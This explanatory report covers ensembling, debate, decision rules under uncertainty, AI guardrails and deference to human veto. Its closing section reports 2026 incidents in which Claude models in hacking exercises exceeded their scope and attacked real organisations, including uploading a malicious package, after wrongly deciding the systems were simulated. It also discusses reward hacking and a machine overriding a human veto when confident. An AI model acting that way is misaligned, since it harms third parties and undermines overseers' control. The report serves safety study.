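The most direct evidence for keeping several hypotheses comes from varying their number. Zhang, Lian and Li did this with a simpler version of their method, which gives every hypothesis the same weight but usually rejects revisions that fit the examples worse. On a task of fitting a straight line, the average squared error fell steadily from 4.53 with one hypothesis to 0.66 with ten. On the even-sum task, accuracy rose from 64% with one hypothesis to 85% with five, then fell to 76% with ten. The ten-hypothesis version scored 90.6% and 97.2% on the same task in two other experiments, so the differences in accuracy may be largely noise.

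Rival hypotheses also help little when the evidence already leaves only one plausible answer. When Liu told the agent to search for evidence that would distinguish its hypotheses, accuracy on the four-fact questions fell from 49.1% to 47.2%. This happened because the agent often had only one serious candidate by the middle of a run and spent its remaining searches eliminating alternatives it had made up.

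## Sampling many answers, voting and debate

When a model lists several hypotheses in a single run, an early misreading can affect every entry. A model can also keep several interpretations open by answering the original question in separate runs. It may commit to an answer within a few sentences in any one run, but it generates each run without the text of the others, so it may commit to different answers in different runs.

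The simplest method of this kind is *self-consistency*, which dates from 2022. The model writes several chains of thought for the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and the most frequent final answer is chosen. It originally raised accuracy by 5 to 17 percentage points over a single chain, according to *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026).

### The arithmetic of voting

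Suppose five independent voters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four voters are right. Now suppose that half the time all five share one draw, perhaps because the same phrase in the question pushes them all toward the same answer. The vote is then only as accurate as one voter, so overall accuracy is 0.5 × 68% + 0.5 × 60% = 64%. The majority of a thousand independent voters would almost always be right, but if they all shared one draw half the time, overall accuracy could never exceed 80%.

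Voting also amplifies errors. A majority vote among five independent voters who are each right 40% of the time is right only 32% of the time. With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is the most probable one. Voting over many samples from one model therefore finds the model's most probable answer, and helps only when that answer is right.

Hard questions often fail this condition. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds that voting hurt one small model on 57% of a set of graduate-level science problems. It hurt another model, which was barely better than guessing before voting, on 66%. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two models with at most a billion parameters on mathematics. Voting replaced a correct single answer with a wrong one on 3 to 10.5% of prompts, and in one setup it did this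 more often than it corrected a wrong answer.

### Tree search and merged reasoning

Voting compares finished answers, while *tree search* compares partial ones. The model proposes several next steps, an evaluator scores each resulting partial solution, and the program extends the best ones. Researchers applied this method to language models in 2023.

Suppose the task is to make 24 from 2, 5 and 7. Possible first steps include 7 × 2 = 14, 7 × 5 = 35 and 7 + 5 = 12. Only the last leads to a solution, because 12 × 2 = 24. But an evaluator that scores each step by how close the new number is to 24 ranks 14 first, 35 second and 12 third. A search that keeps only the two highest-ranked partial solutions therefore drops the only useful one.

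In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) point out that tree search typically needs an external evaluator, and they present a method that works without one. They train a model to write several chains of thought in parallel, blocking attention between them so that no chain can influence another. When the first chain finishes, all of them stop, and the model reads them all before writing one answer. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems, with the same maximum number of reasoning tokens in each row.

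| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One long chain | 49.8% | 68.9% |
| Vote among eight chains | 60.4% | 76.4% |
| ParaThinker with eight chains | 63.2% | 77.0% |

Wen and colleagues report an average advantage over voting of 4.3 points for the smaller model and 2.0 for the larger. Those averages include runs with only two chains, where voting means picking one at random. With eight chains the advantage is 2.8 and 0.6 points, so most of the improvement over a single chain comes from starting several times, and voting captures nearly all of it. Merging also seems to require training. When the researchers gave the original small model eight finished chains as ordinary text, its accuracy fell to 35.7%.

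### How often models make the same mistake

Repeated runs of one model share its blind spots, and different models also share many errors, which limits the benefit of having them vote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some agreement above 33% is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but shared errors make a vote less reliable whatever their cause. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

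When models share errors, a vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

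effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their φ was 0.391, so they were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes, and adding more judges like them could not raise that above 2.6. The panel scored 72.0%, barely more than its best member's 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates should have reached about 94%. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

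Mixing model families lowers the correlation but does not necessarily reduce the number of shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two models both accept a false claim as

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose both rates are 20%. At a correlation of 0.36, which is the average the researchers found within a family, the models accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. At 0.26, their average across families, the figure is 8.2%. If the model from outside the family is slightly worse and accepts 24% of false claims, it rises again to 9.2%. In the actual measurements, which used probes on 15 open models, pairs from different families shared slightly fewer false acceptances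 with one type of probe and slightly more with another.

Correlations between pairs of models also understate how often all the models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 competition mathematics problems, and every model failed the same 17. That is 5.2% of the problems, while the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. Any method that picks one of the models' answers, by vote or otherwise, could therefore score at most 94.8% on these problems.

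### Many wordings of one answer

A model asked to clean up a folder might write sixteen replies that differ in every sentence but all propose sorting the files. The vote would be unanimous, but it would give no information about whether the user wanted anything deleted.

*Post-training*, which turns a program for continuing text into an assistant, makes such sameness more likely. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced it through the published versions of Olmo 3, an open model. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. Two fully trained versions kept only 34% and 38% of the original model's variety in meaning, although their vocabulary was at least as varied. By one measure, the 16 answers contained about 1.8 distinct ones, down from 3.4.

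Voting raised the original model's accuracy on school mathematics by 24 points, and raised the accuracy of the version trained to reason by 0.4 points. Most of this difference is probably because the reasoning version already solved 93% of the problems in one attempt. Two versions that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems allow a fairer comparison. The one with more varied correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. On questions built around popular misconceptions, voting lowered the accuracy of every version.

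Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming tasks, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. The training data also mattered. The reasoning version lost most of its variety while learning from answers written by two other models. Versions made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the original model kept 93% of the variety, but solved only 50 to 61% of the school mathematics problems.

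Prompts can widen the range of answers again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes *Verbalized Sampling*, in which the model lists several answers with a probability for each, and a program draws one according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that asking for all the answers works about as well.

Researchers disagree about how much prompting can increase the diversity of models' answers. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that nobody can fix the lack of diversity after training. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, find that prompting reliably increases diversity. They also argue that an earlier paper, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), exaggerated how similar models' answers are by using answers to unrelated prompts as the baseline, though some of the effect remains under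 a stricter comparison. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) suggests that both sides are partly right. Its prompts gave models more freedom to vary their stories, but the stories remained much less varied than the original models'. Larger assistants were also generally less varied than smaller ones.

Training can address the cause more directly. *PRISM* (2026) reviews methods that reward rare outcomes or differences in meaning during reinforcement learning. It also warns that adding example solutions is not enough if training still collapses them into one dominant kind.

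### What debate adds to the vote

In *multi-agent debate*, which became popular in 2023, several agents first answer a question independently. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning and revises its own, and after a few rounds the agents vote. Any improvement may come from the discussion or from the vote alone. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two effects using five copies of one model on seven tests.

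| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the whole difference between voting and debate comes from one arithmetic test, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six tests, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with the martingale rule, under which an agent's expected next belief equals its present one. Suppose each agent starts with the equivalent of three observations for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer a 60% probability. It then reads five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, and adds them to its count. On average, three are right and two are wrong, which gives (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), still 60%. A single debate may move agents towards or away from the right answer,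 but the average belief across debates doesn't change. This model counts each message only as a vote and leaves out the quality of the arguments. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory in which debate can outperform voting under certain conditions.

In more recent measurements, discussion had almost no benefit. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debates among three copies of a model with the same copies reconsidering alone. Debate beat a vote by about one percentage point in two models and by a smaller, uncertain amount in a third. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than when the copies reconsidered alone.

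Batra and colleagues also used forced answering on agents that changed their answers. In debates among copies of Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the new answers were already in place before the agent wrote any reasoning, compared with 22.3% when it reconsidered alone. The agent had already read the others' reasoning, which influenced it more than their answers alone did, so an early switch could still be a response to their arguments. But the agent's own written argument was often not what changed its answer.

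When Choi and colleagues gave agents different roles, debate beat voting on one of two tests. On medical questions, with roles such as doctor and psychologist, the best debate scored 84.2% and voting scored 82.4%. On school mathematics, voting scored 93.7% and debate scored 89.0%. Debate can also be used for oversight, where two models argue before a judge who could not answer alone. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) cites earlier work in which this helped when only the debaters could read the source text, but had mixed results otherwise.

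### When agents converge on a confident error

A single round of discussion can remove nearly all disagreement without making the group more accurate. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven companies judge whether programs were correct, first separately and then after seeing one another's verdicts and reasons. On 291 programs, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Before the debate, two thirds of the panel's wrong verdicts had at least one dissenter, but by the third round every wrong verdict was unanimous.

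Persuasion explains little of this rise in unanimity. When the judges reconsidered without seeing anyone else's verdict, unanimity rose by about 80% as much. When they saw the verdicts but not the reasons, it rose by 92% as much. Shu had to drop more than half of the original 600 programs because at least one judge's reply was unreadable. The dropped programs were disproportionately the contested ones, so the figures describe the easier cases.

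In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that when three models initially disagreed on a question, they ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer 23.9% of the time. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65 of them to agents reinforcing each other's false assumptions. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn and Satija (2025) saw accuracy fall during debates even when strong models outnumbered weak ones.

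Agents may rarely change their positions when they discuss matters of opinion. Qian had groups of recent models discuss 50 political and social questions, and their final choice matched their first in over 92% of comparisons. Instructions easily changed the tone, however, with 71 to 96% of replies reporting strong agreement under friendly instructions and 10 to 19% under hostile ones. A transcript full of objections is therefore weak evidence that the participants are still considering more than one position.

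### Ensembles of reward models

A *reward model*, usually trained on human preferences, scores a language model's replies, and developers train the language model to earn high scores. If the reward model has a flaw, the language model can learn to exploit it, which is called *reward hacking*. Using an ensemble of reward models offers some protection. If three of them score a reply 9, 3 and 2, the disagreement suggests that the 9 is an error, and training that uses the lowest score or penalises disagreement will give the reply little reward.

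If all three have learned to score longer replies higher, they may give a padded reply 9, 9 and 9, with no disagreement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that disagreement reveals errors specific to one judge but not an error that all judges share. Averaging has the same limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with n unbiased reward models, the loss from their errors shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, but shared mistakes remain however many models developers add. Shared mistakes are a bigger problem in training than in an ordinary vote, because training searches for replies that score well, including those that the whole ensemble overrates.

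In an early test, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking. Ensembles worked better when their members had differed since the start of pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But some exploits still succeeded because every member made similar errors.

### What a vote discards

A vote can lose a right answer that only a minority gave. In the Colombian law test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote was right on only 84.3%. Recovering the lost answers is difficult because overruling the majority can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Shu cites an experiment in which a model read the whole debate and could overturn the result. Only 42.7% of its reversals were improvements, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. A more cautious, specially trained system got 81.2% of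 its reversals right. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) instead trains a model to read all the candidate solutions and combine them, so that a good argument can count even if it appears only once.

Keeping only the winning answer also discards information about how divided the agents were. In Shu's first round, before any discussion, the panel was right on 65.3% of the programs where it split four to three and on 85.5% of the rest. Even a unanimous vote can hide doubt. If three agents each assign a probability of 55% to one answer and 45% to another, the vote is three to zero, but their average belief is still 55 to 45.

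Wang and colleagues preserve this information by averaging the agents' probabilities and keeping every answer above a threshold. They set the threshold on questions with known answers, so that the right answer is kept at least 95% of the time. If exactly one answer remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it passes the question to a person. The method flagged 81.9% of the cases in which all the agents had agreed on a wrong answer. Simpler probability thresholds caught about as many, but without the 95% guarantee. Other rules let a minority of agents block an action by raising concerns.

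For agents that carry out tasks in many steps, checking whether several runs agree may be more useful than taking the majority answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* ran agents several times on the same questions and found that majority voting raised accuracy by at most 2 points, because an early wrong action often led to the same wrong result. Answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left roughly 40% of the questions unanswered.

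## Choosing an action while several interpretations remain possible

An open interpretation affects the outcome only through a *decision rule*, a rule for choosing an action based on how probable each interpretation is and what is at stake under each. For example, an agent that answers only when several of its runs agree uses its doubt to decide what to do. But an agent can also state a doubt and then act as if it had none, as models have done in real incidents.

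### When a small doubt should stop an action

Suppose an action gains 1 if the harmless interpretation is true and loses 1,000 if the harmful one is. Doing nothing gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability of the harmful interpretation, the expected value of acting is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001p

Suppose acting on an instruction gains 1 if the harmless interpretation is correct and loses 1,000 if the harmful one is. If the harmful interpretation has probability p, the expected value of acting is 1 − 1,001p, which is positive only if p is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. If p is 5%, the expected value is −49.05, so the agent should not act. An agent that acts on the most probable interpretation would go ahead, because the harmless one has a probability of 95%.

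For a gain G and a loss L, acting is worthwhile only if p is below G/(G + L).

| Possible loss, for a gain of 1 | Act only if p is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

When the stakes are equal, choosing the action with the highest expected value is the same as acting on the most probable interpretation. Improbable interpretations matter when a mistake would do much more harm than success would do good.

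If a mistake on a real system had been this harmful, the agent that started with a 5% probability that its systems were real would therefore have had reason to stop before its first observation. To go ahead, it would have needed evidence at least 53 times as likely in a simulation as in reality. Four independent observations, each three times as likely in a simulation, would have been enough.

A model's probabilities are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish 0.05% from 0.2%, which lie on either side of the threshold. This hardly matters for a 5% doubt, because acting would still have a negative expected value if the true figure were forty times smaller. The loss from waiting can matter more. If waiting meant a loss of 50, acting despite a 5% doubt would be slightly better.

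### When to ask first

Now suppose the agent can ask a question that settles which interpretation is true, at a cost of c. It acts if the answer is "harmless" and does nothing otherwise, so the expected value of asking is

(1 − p) − c

Asking is better than doing nothing if c < 1 − p. It is better than acting immediately if (1 − p) − c > 1 − 1,001p, which simplifies to c < 1,000p. Asking is the best choice when both conditions hold. The table shows the expected values when c = 0.1.

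| Probability of the harmful interpretation | Act | Do nothing | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 0.00 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 5% | −49.05 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 50% | −499.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 95% | −949.95 | 0 | −0.05 |

With this penalty for asking, the agent should ask whenever the probability of the harmful interpretation is between 0.01% and 90%. It should act without asking only when that probability is below 0.01%, about a tenth of the earlier threshold, so being able to ask at a small penalty makes acting on a guess harder to justify.

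But the user's answer has to be very reliable. Suppose the user mistakenly approves 1% of harmful actions. If the action has a 5% chance of being harmful, asking is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 0.45, before any deduction for the question itself. At 2%, the value falls to −0.05, and the agent would do better to leave the folder alone than to ask and follow the answer.

### How an average can hide a correct minority

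So far the agent has had a single probability of harm, but that number is often an average over several theories of how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which.

Suppose four members of a five-member committee estimate a 1% probability that an action will cause harm, and the fifth estimates 40%. The average is 8.8%, so a rule that blocks actions above 10% would allow this one, even though the real risk is 40% if the fifth member is right. A rule that uses the highest estimate would block the action, and it never underestimates the risk as long as one member is right.

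If the possible loss is a thousand times the possible gain, an agent using the average would also have rejected the action, since the average risk of 8.8% is far above the break-even risk of about 0.1%. An agent that wants the best expected value should use the average, provided it has weighted the theories correctly. An agent that must keep the risk below a limit whichever theory is true should use the highest estimate. However, some worst-case rules of this kind can lead an agent into a series of choices that is sure to lose.

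### The harm bound

A real committee would include some far-fetched theories, and almost any action looks dangerous under one of them. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider only theories that the evidence leaves plausible. Their first theorem makes four assumptions:

- The theories can be listed, even if the list is infinite, and the true one is among them.
- The true theory has a prior probability above zero.
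- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the one the true theory describes.
- No two theories describe the same distribution.

For a given action, the *cautious theory* is the one with the highest value of

posterior probability × predicted probability of harm

The theorem states that, with probability 1, there is some number of observations after which the true probability of harm is never higher than the cautious theory's prediction.

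In the proof, the true theory becomes the most probable one on the list once there is enough data. Any other theory then has a lower posterior, so it can have a higher product only if it predicts more harm. But the theorem doesn't give the number of observations required, so an agent can't tell whether it has seen enough. The third assumption also fails for most agents, because their actions change what they observe next.

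A second theorem drops the last two assumptions. The agent ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If

α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is never higher than the highest prediction among the theories kept. This holds at every step and for every action.

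This works because evidence rarely counts heavily against a true theory. The probability that a true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. For example, a true theory that starts at 10% has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping below 0.5%. If α is less than 0.5%, the theory therefore has at least a 95% chance of always staying on the list.

### Missed harm or paralysis

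The choice of α decides which theories count. Suppose an agent has five theories about the effect of an action.

| Theory | Posterior | Share of the combined posterior down to this row | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 38% | 0.2% |
| C | 15% | 16% | 1% |
| D | 4% | 4% | 30% |
| E | 1% | 1% | 60% |

With α at 10%, the agent keeps A, B and C and estimates the risk at 1%. With α at 2%, it also keeps D, and its estimate rises to 30%. With α at 0.5%, it keeps all five, and its estimate is 60%. The weighted average is 2.1%, so the "cautious" rule is less cautious than the average when α is high.

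Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A higher payout is better, but a payout above a certain limit blows up the machine and ends the game. The player knows the features of each arm and has to learn from the payouts which features are valuable. Before each of up to 25 plays, a guardrail blocked every arm whose estimated risk of an explosion exceeded a set threshold.

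When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost every arm, so explosions were rare but reward was low. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average, sometimes better on both reward and explosions and sometimes worse on both. This test therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the worst plausible theory to the average.

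The guarantee also requires a very small α, because the player considered 1,024 combinations of valuable features, all equally likely at the start. A 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.005%, and the theorem gives no guarantee if α is above roughly 0.1%.

The limit on acceptable risk also matters. If the limit is 10% per play, a player who takes that risk on each of 25 plays has a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at that limit.

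Two problems that Bengio and colleagues leave open affect whether such a rule could work for a language model. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, which would keep the agent cautious forever. A system that has to estimate the probabilities will also make errors, and an agent that proposes many actions may find ones whose risk the system underestimates. The theorems don't cover cases where the correct theory is missing from the list either, which is a serious gap when a language model has to write the list itself.

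The second rule has an advantage when evidence can't distinguish between two interpretations. Suppose one theory is that a sensor reports harm when harm has occurred, and another is that "harm" means whatever the sensor records. As long as the sensor works, both theories predict the same readings, so their relative probabilities never change. An agent that has settled on the second theory would see nothing wrong with disabling the sensor. An agent that follows the second rule with a small enough α very probably keeps both theories until the sensor first fails, and can avoid tampering with the sensor because the first theory predicts harm.

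### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate system, called *Scientist AI*, to make such risk estimates. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability of various harms from an agent's proposed action, and allow the action only if the risk is within limits that people have set. The agent would then not decide how much weight the harmful interpretation gets.

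*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor whose training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". For example, if an operator tells an agent that its systems are simulated, the predictor would treat the message as a fact about what the operator wrote and separately estimate whether the claim is true.

The guardrail divides the odds of harm if the system gives an answer by the odds if it withholds the answer, and blocks the answer if the logarithm of this ratio is above a threshold. If answering raises the risk from 1% to 2%, the value is 0.70, and if it raises the risk from 0.001% to 0.002%, the value is 0.69. This method accounts for the harm that withholding an answer can cause, but it treats the two increases almost alike, although the first adds a thousand times as much risk.

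The main theorem of the 2026 paper concerns whether training could produce a predictor that hides harm:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Each possible predictor has a loss, which measures how far it is from the ideal one. Before training, R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers.

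The theorem does not cover errors caused by too little data, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor. It also measures safety against the ideal Bayesian posterior, not the truth. The posterior is an average over explanations, so incorrect explanations can outweigh correct ones, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it would capture the relevant dangers. They give requirements for the step that labels the training data, but not a finished method.

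Scientist AI is still in development. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as on paper. The interviewer Rob Wiblin also reports their concern that it could arrive too late, because other systems are advancing quickly and matching them is expensive.

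### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

A person can also act as a safeguard. Suppose a machine is unsure what people want, and an action is worth +10 to them with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the machine instead proposes the action to a person who knows which case is true and can veto it, the person will block it only when it would be harmful, which raises the expected value to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

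Allowing a veto gains 6, the expected loss that the person prevents (0.3 × 20). It works like asking the person a question, with no penalty for asking. A machine that aims only to give people what they want, but is uncertain what that is, therefore has a reason to let them stop it, even without a separate rule against resisting a veto.

The objection is that this reason weakens as the machine becomes certain. The table shows what happens as the probability of the bad case falls. The last column assumes that the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, in both directions.

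| Probability of the bad case | Act | Allow a veto, perfect person | Allow a veto, fallible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

If the person never makes mistakes, the veto never makes things worse, but its value shrinks to zero as the probability of the bad case falls. When the person can make mistakes, the machine's expected outcome is better if it ignores them once that probability is below about 5.3%.

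Uncertainty protects people least when a machine is confident and wrong. If its confidence is justified, ignoring the person does little harm. But a machine that puts the bad case at 1% when the evidence supports 30% would bypass the person and expect to gain by it, even though allowing a veto would be worth far more than acting. Models can become confident in wrong answers by building on their own text. A machine that never considered what people actually want could also grow more certain as it gathers evidence.

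One response is to require deference whatever the machine believes, as OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec does in setting out how the company's models should behave. An agent must stay within the scope it has agreed with the user, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's best interest. It must also stop when a time limit runs out, and it may not adopt self-preservation or evading shutdown as a goal. These rules apply however confident the agent becomes, though it still has to interpret what the scope includes.

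### Rules for unclear requests

The Model Spec also uses a version of the folder example, in which a user asks an assistant to clean up a desktop and the assistant deletes all the files. If a user's intent is unclear, the model should give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess. It should also state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. An agent should be more careful and keep the expected harm from irreversible mistakes low. If it still can't be sure, it may make reasonable assumptions "while ensuring acceptability across plausible scenarios".

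Choosing an action while several interpretations remain possible often means finding an alternative to the obvious ones. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to delete old promotional emails, and the assistant offers to archive them so that the user can get them back. Making a backup before a deletion also allows recovery. Suppose acting is worth 1 if the interpretation is right and loses 1,000 if it is wrong. With a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected value of acting is −49.05. If a backup reduces the possible loss to 5 but subtracts 0.05 for the extra work, the expected value rises to 0.95 − 0.25 − 0.05, or 0.65. Asking first, with a penalty of 0.1, is still slightly better at 0.85, but the backup doesn't depend on the user being available or giving the right answer.

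OpenAI also warns against asking users too many questions, because people who have to confirm every trivial step may get used to approving everything. Instead, the model should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want.

A request can also be unclear because many kinds of people might send it. If the model has only the message to go on, it has to choose the reply that is best across the whole group. Suppose 1,000 people send a message and 50 of them intend harm. A full answer gains 1 for each harmless sender and loses 1,000 for each harmful one. A partial answer, which leaves out the most dangerous details, gains 0.8 for each harmless sender and loses 10 for each harmful one. In total, the full answer loses 49,050 and the partial answer gains 260.

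| Reply to all 1,000 people | Total gain | Total loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 950 | 50,000 | −49,050 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial answer | 760 | 500 | +260 |

The partial answer is best here, even though it isn't ideal for anyone in the group. If only one sender in 10,000 intended harm, the full answer would be best. Asking about intentions helps less than asking about a folder, because a person who intends harm can lie, so the useful options are mostly different replies.

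OpenAI's default is to assume good intentions, with fixed limits on some content, such as instructions for building a bomb. This approach makes sense if the answers to most requests could do little damage in the wrong hands. For the few answers that could do great damage, even a very small share of people who would misuse them is enough to justify refusing everyone.

These rules come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI revised the Spec again in October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The rules describe a target, and OpenAI does not claim in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that its models already meet it perfectly.

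Under the Model Spec, an agent that thinks it is probably in a simulation or a test should also act as if its actions have real effects unless somebody explicitly tells it otherwise. An agent that follows this rule doesn't need to estimate whether a doubt is above or below 0.1%. But the exception makes it rely on what it is told, and an operator who says a system is simulated may be mistaken.

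## When a model must judge whether a situation is real or a test

Developers use *capture-the-flag* exercises to test how well their models can break into computers. In these exercises, a model has to find a secret piece of text (the flag) on another machine. In several such exercises in 2026, Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

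### How the models read their surroundings

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, each with a different model. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, the model wrote that the site's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it wrote that uploading to the real site would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then became fairly confident that the site was simulated.

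Two of the model's reasons for thinking it was in a simulation were that it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the site's secure connections and that the clocks showed 2026. The organisations were genuine. The year was 2026, so a real system would show the same date, and the date was not evidence of a simulation. When security scanners later installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors.

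An internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It found genuine security certificates, but also some replies that seemed to arrive too fast. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet, though that hypothesis should have a very low prior. It then attacked real systems that it took for other competitors' targets, and stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

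Claude Opus 4.7 found a company with almost the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. It correctly identified the company as real but assumed that it was taking part. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept it running. The model never described its surroundings as simulated, but it treated another organisation's machines as part of the exercise.

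The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access. The model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a project maintained by a real person, whom it called a "persona". The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

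### Anthropic's first account

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) largely accepted the models' stated beliefs. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. UK AISI was more cautious about its own incident. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute's researchers were not yet sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

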